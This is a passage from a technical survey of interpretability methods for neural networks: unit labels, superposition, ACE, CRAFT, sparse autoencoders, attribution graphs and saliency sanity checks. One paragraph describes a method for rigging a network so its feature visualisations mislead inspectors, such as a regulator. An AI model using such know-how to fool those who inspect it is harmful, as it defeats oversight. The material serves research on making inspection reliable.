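A larger network has more units, so each might need to represent fewer things. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, some trained on about one million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people took part in the same kind of test, which covered 84 randomly chosen units per network.

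When shown photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest, and the newest designs seemed slightly harder. The study didn't include the largest vision models of the time, one of which had 22 billion parameters, so models of that size might still be easier to interpret.

This result is compatible with Bau and colleagues' earlier finding of more concepts in ResNet than in GoogLeNet or AlexNet. They counted the distinct concepts in a whole layer, and a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how readable an average unit is. A network can have more readable units in total without having a larger share of them.

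For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most extreme photographs in the questions with slightly less extreme ones, which still activated the unit more strongly than about 99% of photographs do. People did much worse on this version, and with synthetic images they were close to guessing. A label based on a unit's top examples may therefore describe only a tiny fraction of the inputs that activate it.

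### Doughnuts and feathers

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone who can modify a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a doughnut under feature visualisation. A small classifier distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, and the unit passes on the signal of the network's existing feather unit for photographs and that of its doughnut unit for synthetic images. Doing this to every unit in the last layer lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could use this method to mislead a regulator who relied on visualisations.

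They also found a problem in the unmodified network. Each unit in GoogLeNet's last layer stands for one class, so a good visualisation of the "cat" unit should activate earlier layers in roughly the same way as photographs of cats. They measured how similar the activations were on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two-thirds of the network, visualisations scored close to 0. In many of those layers, visualisations of "cat" and photographs of pizzas produced activations about equally similar to those for photographs of cats.

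Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. But the evidence comes from one network and one visualisation method, and people in Borowski and colleagues' study learned something useful from such pictures. The advice to use visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, seems right.

A better regulariser might make the pictures more natural, but a unit's maximum would still reveal little about how it responds to other inputs. For example, the units 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂, with inputs between 0 and 1, both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualisations are identical. But for the input (1, 0), the first outputs 0.9 and the second 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the maximum and minimum doesn't guarantee that we can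 predict which of the two another input's activation will be closer to. Like Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about attributions, this is a worst-case result.

### Labels written by a language model

Looking at examples for every unit of a large network would take people far too long. According to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, Bills and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a language model should do it. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label every unit in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Their approach works roughly as follows:

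1. Find excerpts of text that strongly activate the unit.
2. Show them to a language model, with the activations marked, and ask for a short description of what the unit responds to.
3. Give only the description to a second model, called the simulator, and have it predict the unit's activation on each word of other texts.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

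*NeuronScope* (2026) still scores descriptions by this correlation, which is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations.

The score depends heavily on the test texts. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on "Paris" and 0 on every other word, but its label is "European capitals". In a 20-word text that mentions Paris four times and no other capital, the simulator's predictions are perfect and the score is 1. In a 20-word text that mentions Paris once and three other capitals once each, the simulator is wrong about three words and the score falls to 0.46. A label that is too broad can therefore score well if most of the test texts are ones that activate the unit.

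*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied two stricter tests to the GPT-4 labels. The first checked whether a unit was active on all texts that fit its description and on no others. The second changed the unit's activation and checked whether the model's behaviour changed as the description implied. Even the labels that scored highest under the original method had high error rates and little or no causal effect. A good correlation is therefore weak evidence that a label is precise, and even weaker evidence that the network uses the unit for the concept in the label.

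*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticises earlier methods for studying only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, because some units may have no clear function for those inputs to reveal. Its method creates new inputs that show the proposed concept and checks whether the unit responds. This can expose a wrong label, but finding a label that is too narrow also requires looking for inputs that activate the unit without showing the concept.

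*ADAG* (2026) uses a language model to write two kinds of description for a unit. The first describes the texts that activate the unit, and the model's instructions state that the activation on a word can't depend on later words. The second describes which next words the unit makes more or less likely. The two can differ, since a unit that responds to the name of a country might raise the probability of that country's capital.

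### The same unit on different texts

A label can be wrong even when it fits every example a researcher has looked at. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) examined the sentences that most activated individual units of BERT. A unit's top sentences in one dataset often shared an obvious pattern, but its top sentences in another dataset shared a different one. The paper attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, which each cover only a narrow range of English sentences. For example, a unit that responds to numbers might seem to detect scores in sports reports and dates in history books. Researchers should therefore test a label on several kinds of text before trusting it.

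Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how much a sample can show about a label. They point out that training searches for a network that fits a concept, while labelling searches for a concept that fits a unit. This allows them to adapt standard results from learning theory. Suppose we turn each activation into "on" or "off" and score a concept by the share of images on which it agrees with the unit. With n images and |C| candidate concepts, every score is within

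√(ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n))

of its true value, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.023. The chosen concept's true score is then at most 0.046 below that of the best concept on the list.

Agreement is a poor measure for rare concepts. If a unit is on for 5% of images and a concept appears in 1%, they agree on at least 94% of images even if they never occur together. IoU avoids this problem by counting only images where the unit is on or the concept is present, but this makes the sample smaller. If 500 of the 10,000 images qualify, the margin grows to about 0.10, which is large compared with many of the IoUs that Bau and colleagues reported.

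The guarantee assumes that the list of concepts is finite and that the images are drawn independently from the distribution of interest. It therefore does not cover the BERT illusion, where the distribution changes.

Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a label is. They resample the images with replacement 100 times, repeat the labelling on each sample, and report the most frequent labels that together account for at least 95 of the runs. On ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable and more concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model that matches images with text and produced labels such as "fostering".

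They prove a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right label, but only under the stronger assumptions that the right concept is on the list and that its true score exceeds every other concept's by a fixed margin. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images, so the bound is probably too optimistic. Many units may also have no single right label.

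### More concepts than units

Units that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. Bau and colleagues found a unit in GoogLeNet that responded to both white ellipsoids and jets. *DUNE* (2026) describes two in Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google. One responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and the other to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. An automated evaluation scored the second unit's label 0.93, so a high score doesn't show that a unit has a single meaning. *DUNE* splits such units into subunits that respond to more specific patterns, such as cell biology or sports scores.

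A common explanation for polysemantic units is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units. Suppose a layer with two units has to represent snow, stripes and text in a picture. It can assign each concept a direction, with 120 degrees between any two. The activations are (1, 0) for snow, (−0.5, 0.87) for stripes and (−0.5, −0.87) for text. When a picture shows several concepts, the layer adds their activations. Later layers can test for a concept by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction.

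| Picture shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Dot product for snow | For stripes | For text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Stripes | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Text | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Snow and stripes | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first unit responds to all three concepts, and the second responds to stripes and text with opposite signs, so neither unit stands for one concept. If the picture shows only one or two concepts, the dot products are still positive for exactly those concepts. If it shows all three, their activations cancel, and the network can't distinguish the picture from an empty one.

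Superposition therefore works best when concepts rarely occur together, as is true of most things a network might need to recognise. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that stored more concepts than they had units when each concept was rare. A layer with hundreds of units instead of two has room for far more directions that interfere with each other only slightly.

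This is compatible with Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment, which shows that single units are easier to label than random directions but doesn't rule out other directions that are easier still. Superposition may not explain every unit that looks polysemantic. A GoogLeNet unit that responds to both horses and dogs, for example, might simply detect four-legged animals.

One response is to change the network so that its units are easier to label. Anthropic tried this with a new activation function called SoLU. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of that work, the share of units for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%, with no loss in the model's performance. But the change may have made some other concepts harder to find. Another response is to leave the network as it is and use sparse autoencoders to look for directions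 in its activations that are easier to interpret than single units.

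## Can a network's own concepts be found without naming them first?

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thought of and collected examples for. If a classifier recognises basketball pictures by the players' jerseys, an analyst who tests only "ball" and "hoop" will miss this. Several methods therefore use an algorithm to look for recurring patterns in a network's activations, which people name afterwards.

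### Sorting pieces of pictures

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE, which explains one class of an image classifier at a time:

1. Take about 50 pictures of the class and cut each one into segments at three scales, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per picture, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
2. Stretch every segment to the size of a full picture, run it through the network and record the activations in one layer.
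3. Sort the segments into clusters with similar activations, and discard those far from the centre of their cluster. Each remaining cluster counts as a concept.
4. Use the segments in each cluster as the examples for TCAV, and rank the concepts by their TCAV scores.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet's large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For "police van", ACE rated the lettering on the van as important, but not the asphalt under it. For "basketball", it ranked the players' jerseys above the ball. They then looked at 50 of the training pictures for "basketball" and found a jersey in 48.

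Thirty people tried to spot the odd one out among six segments. They succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with hand-labelled concepts. When they described a concept in one word, just over half chose the most common word or a synonym. The concepts are clearly coherent, but ACE discards segments that don't fit. A coherent cluster may also be irrelevant to the network.

A better test of relevance was to paste segments from a class's four top concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. For these classes, the segments are usually enough for the network to identify the class, even when they are out of their normal arrangement.

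### Splitting activations into parts

ACE puts each segment in exactly one cluster, although a segment might show both a saw blade and a tree trunk. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, instead treat activations as a sum of concepts. They take random crops from pictures that the network assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, and put the activations in a table A, with a row for each crop and a column for each unit. An algorithm then looks for two smaller tables whose product comes as close as possible to A:

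A ≈ UWᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W

W contains a direction for each concept, and U gives the amount of each concept in each crop. Suppose a layer has three units, and the directions are (2, 0, 1) for "blade" and (0, 1, 1) for "trunk". A crop with activations (4, 3, 5) then contains 2 of blade and 3 of trunk, because 2 × (2, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (4, 3, 5). Because negative numbers aren't allowed, one concept can't cancel another, which makes the concepts easier to interpret. The analyst still has to choose the number of concepts, and different sets of concepts can fit A equally well.

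If a concept seems too broad, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and repeats the procedure on an earlier layer. When people were shown a crop and asked which group it fitted better, they chose the narrower concept's group about 75% of the time.

CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score with a measure called the total Sobol index. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network to get an output Y. The index of concept i is

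Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except i)] / Var(Y)

This is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when only concept i's multiplier can vary. If Y is the product of two multipliers, each concept has an index of 4/7. The two indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the multipliers. When Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance, the class score fell faster with this ranking than with TCAV's.

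In a test of ACE and CRAFT, people studied a classifier's predictions together with explanations, then had to predict its output for new pictures. The table shows their accuracy divided by that of people who received no explanations.

| Task | Best heatmap method | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.53 |
| Types of leaf | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

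On huskies and wolves, people with CRAFT predicted the network correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 62% without explanations. Part of the gain came from heatmaps showing where each concept appears, since CRAFT's concepts alone scored 1.38. This test is more convincing than a vote on which explanation looks best, because participants had to predict what the network would do. But on foxes, people shown either concept method predicted the classifier less well than people shown no explanation.

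### How much a list of concepts covers

ACE and CRAFT can rank the concepts they find, but a ranking doesn't reveal whether the list leaves out something important. Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for this. They measure how strongly each concept is present in a layer, train a small network to rebuild the layer's activations from those measurements alone, and let the rest of the original network make its prediction. Then

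completeness = (accuracy with concepts only − accuracy of guessing) / (original accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose a classifier with ten equally common classes is normally 90% accurate, but 70% accurate when it receives only the information the concepts preserve. Random guessing would be 10% accurate, so the concepts' completeness is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. Yeh and colleagues also use Shapley values to divide this score among the concepts.

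A high completeness score is informative only if the list of concepts is short. If we measure concepts by dot products, any set with as many independent directions as the layer has units determines the activations exactly, so even random directions would score 1. The score also depends on the sample. If every cow in the pictures stands on grass and no other animal does, "grass" alone can preserve the accuracy on cows, even if the network recognises them by their shape.

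### A dictionary larger than the layer

A short list of concepts for each class does not suit a language model, which has to deal with almost any subject. Because of superposition, a layer may also represent many more concepts than it has units. Sparse autoencoders look for all of them at once, without reference to any class. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version, which has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

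z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The vector h contains the layer's activations for one token. The encoder multiplies it by a table of weights Wₑ, adds the biases bₑ, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0. This gives an activation zⱼ for each of the m latents. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction dⱼ (normally of length 1) by its activation, then sums the results and adds a bias b to get the reconstruction ĥ. In the loss, ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction, and λ sets how heavily training penalises active latents.

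The earlier example of superposition, with two units and three concepts, shows what the penalty does. A picture with snow and stripes gave the two units activations of (0.5, 0.87). Latents with the directions for snow, stripes and text can reconstruct these with latent activations of 1, 1 and 0, but activations of 2, 2 and 1 give the same result because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty is 2λ for the first solution and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first, which matches the picture.

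The penalty makes the latent's activation slightly too small. For a picture with only snow, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2 rather than at 1. Newer variants limit the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps only the k most active latents for each token, BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

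A preference for few active latents can also merge concepts. If snow and stripes often occur together, one latent with the direction (0.5, 0.87) can represent the pair with an activation of 1, which halves the penalty. The "snow" latent would then not activate on snowy pictures with stripes, and someone who looked only at the pictures that do activate it would miss this. Researchers have found a similar problem in language models and call it feature absorption.

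*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) applied the method to a small transformer and found latents for DNA sequences and legal language, among others. In 2024, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Researchers choose the number of latents before training, so these figures are not counts of concepts. About 65% of the 34 million latents were never active on a large sample of text.

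### Labelling and testing the latents

Researchers use a language model to label latents, much as they do for units. To score a label, Korznikov and colleagues give the label and 100 new passages, half of which activate the latent, to a second copy of the model and ask which ones do. The second copy's accuracy is the latent's score, so guessing would give 0.5.

Researchers test whether a latent affects the model by changing the latent's activation and observing the output. In the best-known case, Anthropic held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum activation, and the model generated text saying it was the bridge.

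A stricter test, RAVEL, also checks for side effects. To make the model place Paris in Japan, researchers choose some of the latents and replace their values for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". The model should still answer that people in Paris speak French. The RAVEL score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

Labels and interventions can show that a latent is readable and has an effect, but not that it belongs to the model's own set of concepts, if such a set exists. Several results from 2025 suggested that many latents do not belong to it.

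### Other runs, random networks and simpler methods

Two sparse autoencoders can learn different latents from the same data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 latents for one part of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, different runs shared only about 30% of their latents. The older kind of autoencoder, which uses the penalty λ, learned more consistent latents across runs than TopK did. Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should treat the latents as a useful way to break down activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also argues that sparse autoencoders can work equally well without having reproducible latents.

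The other 70% may still be right. If a model represents more concepts than a dictionary has room for, two runs may find different ones. An analyst who finds no latent for postcode can't conclude that the model has no such concept, because another run might find one.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on untrained language models with random weights. The latents received labels that scored about as well as those from trained models. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a sparse autoencoder can find a latent for "Paris" that reflects the text and not anything the network has learned. A high label score is therefore not good evidence of learned concepts. Hewitt and Liang compared their probes with probes for random labels to address the same problem.

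In practical tasks, simpler methods often did better than sparse autoencoders. AxBench (Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods could detect a concept in a text and make a model write about it. For detection, the best method was to take the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, as many analysts do to compute a CAV. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

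In the same year, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. An ordinary linear probe worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. Probes that used a small number of sparse autoencoder latents could match it on familiar kinds of request but did clearly worse on new ones. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

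Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that these comparisons leave out the main reason for using them. A linear probe or a difference of averages requires labelled examples, so somebody must already suspect the concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder might reveal one that nobody had thought of. This seems right, but it considerably narrows the case for sparse autoencoders. An analyst who can name the concept should use a probe, while others might search the autoencoder's latents for hypotheses to test by other means.

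### Almost as good with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues posed the strongest challenge in 2026. They began with artificial activations whose true concepts they knew. To make each sample, they added together about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, in varying amounts. Some directions occurred in 6% of samples and others in only about three per million. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these samples, with the right number of latents.

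TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a variant with nested dictionaries) all explained about 71% of the variance of the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. In an easier version of the test, where every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions and BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although BatchTopK's reconstruction would have looked reasonably good to anyone who didn't know the true directions. Real concepts are not random directions that occur independently, so these percentages may not carry over to language models. But they show that a method can reconstruct activations well and still miss almost all of the true directions.

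Korznikov and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on Google's language model Gemma 2 2B and compared them with deliberately weakened versions. In one, each latent's direction had to stay close to its random starting point.

| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
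| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damaging than they look, because the "near random" latents could still learn a good deal. The rule allowed any direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, an angle of up to 37 degrees. The layer has 2,304 units, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given concept. Training can raise that to about 0.6 without turning the direction more than 37 degrees.

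When the directions were completely fixed, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58, and RAVEL scores fell from between 0.72 and 0.74 to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learning the directions evidently helps. But scores on the test of recognising a concept from one latent barely changed. In one setting, learned and fixed directions both scored 0.70, probably because the best of 73,728 latents will fit almost any concept fairly well by chance.

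Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They suggest that anyone proposing a new variant should show that it clearly beats the random versions. This is a sensible minimum, and many published successes have not met it.

Some of the favourable evidence from 2026 has the same weakness. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues, 2026) uses latents to explain why a network represents two pictures as similar. The researchers remove one latent's contribution at a time and record how much the similarity falls. From 1,500 of these measurements, a linear model predicted the original similarity of new pairs with an R² above 0.87, better than the alternatives they tried.

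But if similarity is a plain dot product, the 1,500 numbers add up to about twice the similarity whenever the reconstruction is good, whatever the latents stand for. Roberts and colleagues used cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, which are more complicated, but their test probably still measures the quality of the reconstruction more than the meaning of the latents. Their more useful result is that removing a latent produced activations closer to those of real pictures than covering or blurring part of the picture did, so latents may help analysts avoid off-distribution inputs.

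### Tracing one prompt

Even a perfect dictionary would only list the concepts a model represents. To explain how the model reaches an answer, we also need to know how those concepts affect each other. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to try to show this in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

To build an attribution graph, researchers first train cross-layer transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders whose latents imitate what the model's layers compute instead of just reconstructing their activations. For a given prompt, they keep the attention pattern, which determines how much each position takes from the others, the same as in the original model, and add the transcoders' errors back in. The input to each latent is then a weighted sum of the activations of earlier latents, so each connection has a definite size, and the graph shows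 the largest ones.

When the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph runs from latents for Dallas to latents for Texas and then to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues confirmed the Texas step by replacing those latents with ones for California, and the model then answered "Sacramento".

An attribution graph is a local explanation, for three reasons:

- It takes the attention pattern from one prompt as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to those words and may be wrong for a prompt with a different pattern.
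- The added errors also belong to one prompt, and nobody knows what they represent.
- Connections that hold for every prompt are hard to interpret. A dictionary of 30 million latents has about 450 trillion pairs, and many pairs have strong connections even though the two latents are never active together.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their published examples are not representative. Even in the successful cases, they say, the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. The graphs also depend on transcoders, which can match a model's outputs through the wrong steps, as happened in the toy network with known workings.

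### Words a model is ready to use

A July 2026 report from Anthropic describes something more general. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for directions that make a model more likely to produce a given word, now or later, across many contexts. For each layer, they compute

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is the layer's activations at one position, and h_final is the last layer's activations at that position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying J by the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. If a layer's activations align with the direction for "spider", the model is, on average, more inclined to write "spider" at some point.

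The Jacobian lens needs no labels, because each of its directions already corresponds to a word in the vocabulary. For the same reason, it can discover which concepts are active only among those that have a one-token name.

At any moment, only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study. Together they never account for more than 10% of the variance of the activations. The report calls the activations that such small combinations can produce the J-space. It compares the J-space to the global workspace, which in one neuroscientific theory makes a small selection of information available to many processes in the brain at once. The comparison covers what the J-space does and parts of its structure, such as its limited capacity, but not the whole architecture that the theory ascribes to the brain. The report takes no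 position on whether models have experiences.

The best evidence comes from intermediate steps that don't appear in the model's output. When Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped its activation with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

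Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than swapping the numbers directly. If the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

They also tested whether these directions have a special role or are just one of several copies of the concept. For 90 prompts, they computed a direction for the hidden step by averaging activations, without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside had about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder changed the answer 28% of the time, and only 6% when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

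If the J-space makes information available to many processes, one swap should work for many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to the ones for China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling its strength raised this to 101. The swap worked well for countries but badly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that the lens misses.

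The averaging in J could also make the lens miss directions whose effects cancel out. In the network that multiplied x₁ by x₂, the gradient for x₁ is x₂, which averages zero over the data. Similarly, a direction that makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half would hardly appear in J, even if the model used it constantly.

The study also provides some of the best evidence that sparse autoencoders find directions that have a special role in the model's own computation, since its test doesn't depend on labels or reconstruction. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next layer's units amplify different directions. Amplification of the lens's directions reached about ten times the level for random ones. Among a sparse autoencoder's latents, those most closely aligned with the J-space were amplified most, in some layers even more than the lens's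 directions. But the least aligned half of the latents stayed near the random level. Many latents outside the J-space seem to concern grammar and bookkeeping, so they may still have narrow uses that this measurement misses.

These findings do not explain the whole model. In one test, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage with a question about it, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" only at the words of the question. When asked for a famous writer in the passage's language, the model named a French author, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or sentiment judgements. According to Anthropic's own summary of the work, the J-space is not involved in most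 of what a language model does.

The results come mainly from Anthropic's tests of its own models, although researchers can also apply the lens to open models. In their neuroscience commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention that the report changed partly in response to their questions while it was in progress. Their scrutiny was useful, but it was not an independent replication.

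Gurnee and colleagues list further gaps. The lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, some of its output makes no sense to them, and they don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. The lens also returns an unstructured list of words, which may include "spider", "legs" and "eight" but doesn't show how the model connects them.

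## How can one test whether a global explanation is true of the network?

Researchers with a copy of a network can read all its weights and compute its output for any input, but they have no known correct explanation to compare a proposed one with. Instead, they predict what should happen if the proposed explanation is true, then check whether it does. Every such test is indirect and can pass a false explanation or fail a true one.

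### Randomising the network

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when someone destroys what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test heatmap methods in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the network again. The network could only memorise the shuffled labels, so it did well on the training images but no better than guessing on new ones.

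| Method | How it scores each pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The rate at which the class score changes with the pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | From the gradient for the last layer of filters | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to 0 at each ReLU on the way back | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | The product of the previous two | Failed |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | The gradient, or an average of gradients, times the pixel's value | Mixed |

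Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps hardly changed no matter how many of the network's layers had random weights. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a network.

The mixed results depend on whether the comparison includes the signs of the scores. For gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the signed scores lost their correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible much longer. This is partly because gradient × input is 0 wherever the input is 0, whatever the weights are. The background of an MNIST digit, for example, is all zeros, so the shape of the digit shows up even with a random network.

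These are local methods, but SpRAy and other global methods that combine heatmaps inherit their faults. The same kind of check also works on other explanations. For example, sparse autoencoders trained on random networks produced latents with convincing labels.

Later papers disputed the conclusion about Guided Backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an MNIST image contains only the digit. A correct heatmap for the trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network's heatmap may well do so too, so the two can be similar even if the method works perfectly.

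They therefore built tasks where the right heatmap would look different from a random network's. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object and gave different heatmaps for the random network. The evidence is mainly example pictures, but it shows that failing on ordinary images doesn't prove that a method ignores the network.

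Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made two further objections. One is that noise scores well. A standard measure of similarity between heatmaps A and B includes the factor

(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, two maps with a covariance of 0.5 give a factor of about 0.50, while two maps of unrelated noise give 0.005. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore seem extremely sensitive to its weights.

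The other objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, whatever the upper layers do. A correct heatmap should therefore leave the lake blank both before and after the randomisation. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, the class scores remained clearly correlated with the original scores after Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer.

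They also found that Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than the gradient in a test that covered parts of the picture. Several of them had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, but their arguments about noise and the lower layers don't depend on that experiment. It seems reasonable to reject a method if its explanations stay the same on every task, including tasks designed to make them differ. If the explanations do change, that shows only that they depend on the weights, and the amount of change shouldn't be used to rank methods.

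### Removing what seems important

Removal tests delete the inputs that an explanation ranks as important and measure how much the network's predictions worsen. If debt tops a global ranking for the lender's network, setting every applicant's debt to the average should worsen the predictions more than doing the same with a random feature. For images, researchers usually replace the highest-scoring pixels with grey or with a blurred copy.

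The problem, as with shuffling a column, is that the altered inputs are off-distribution. A classifier may fail on a picture full of grey holes because it has never seen such holes, not because they cover anything important.

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019):

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
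2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare this with the accuracy of a network trained after the same share of randomly chosen pixels was replaced.

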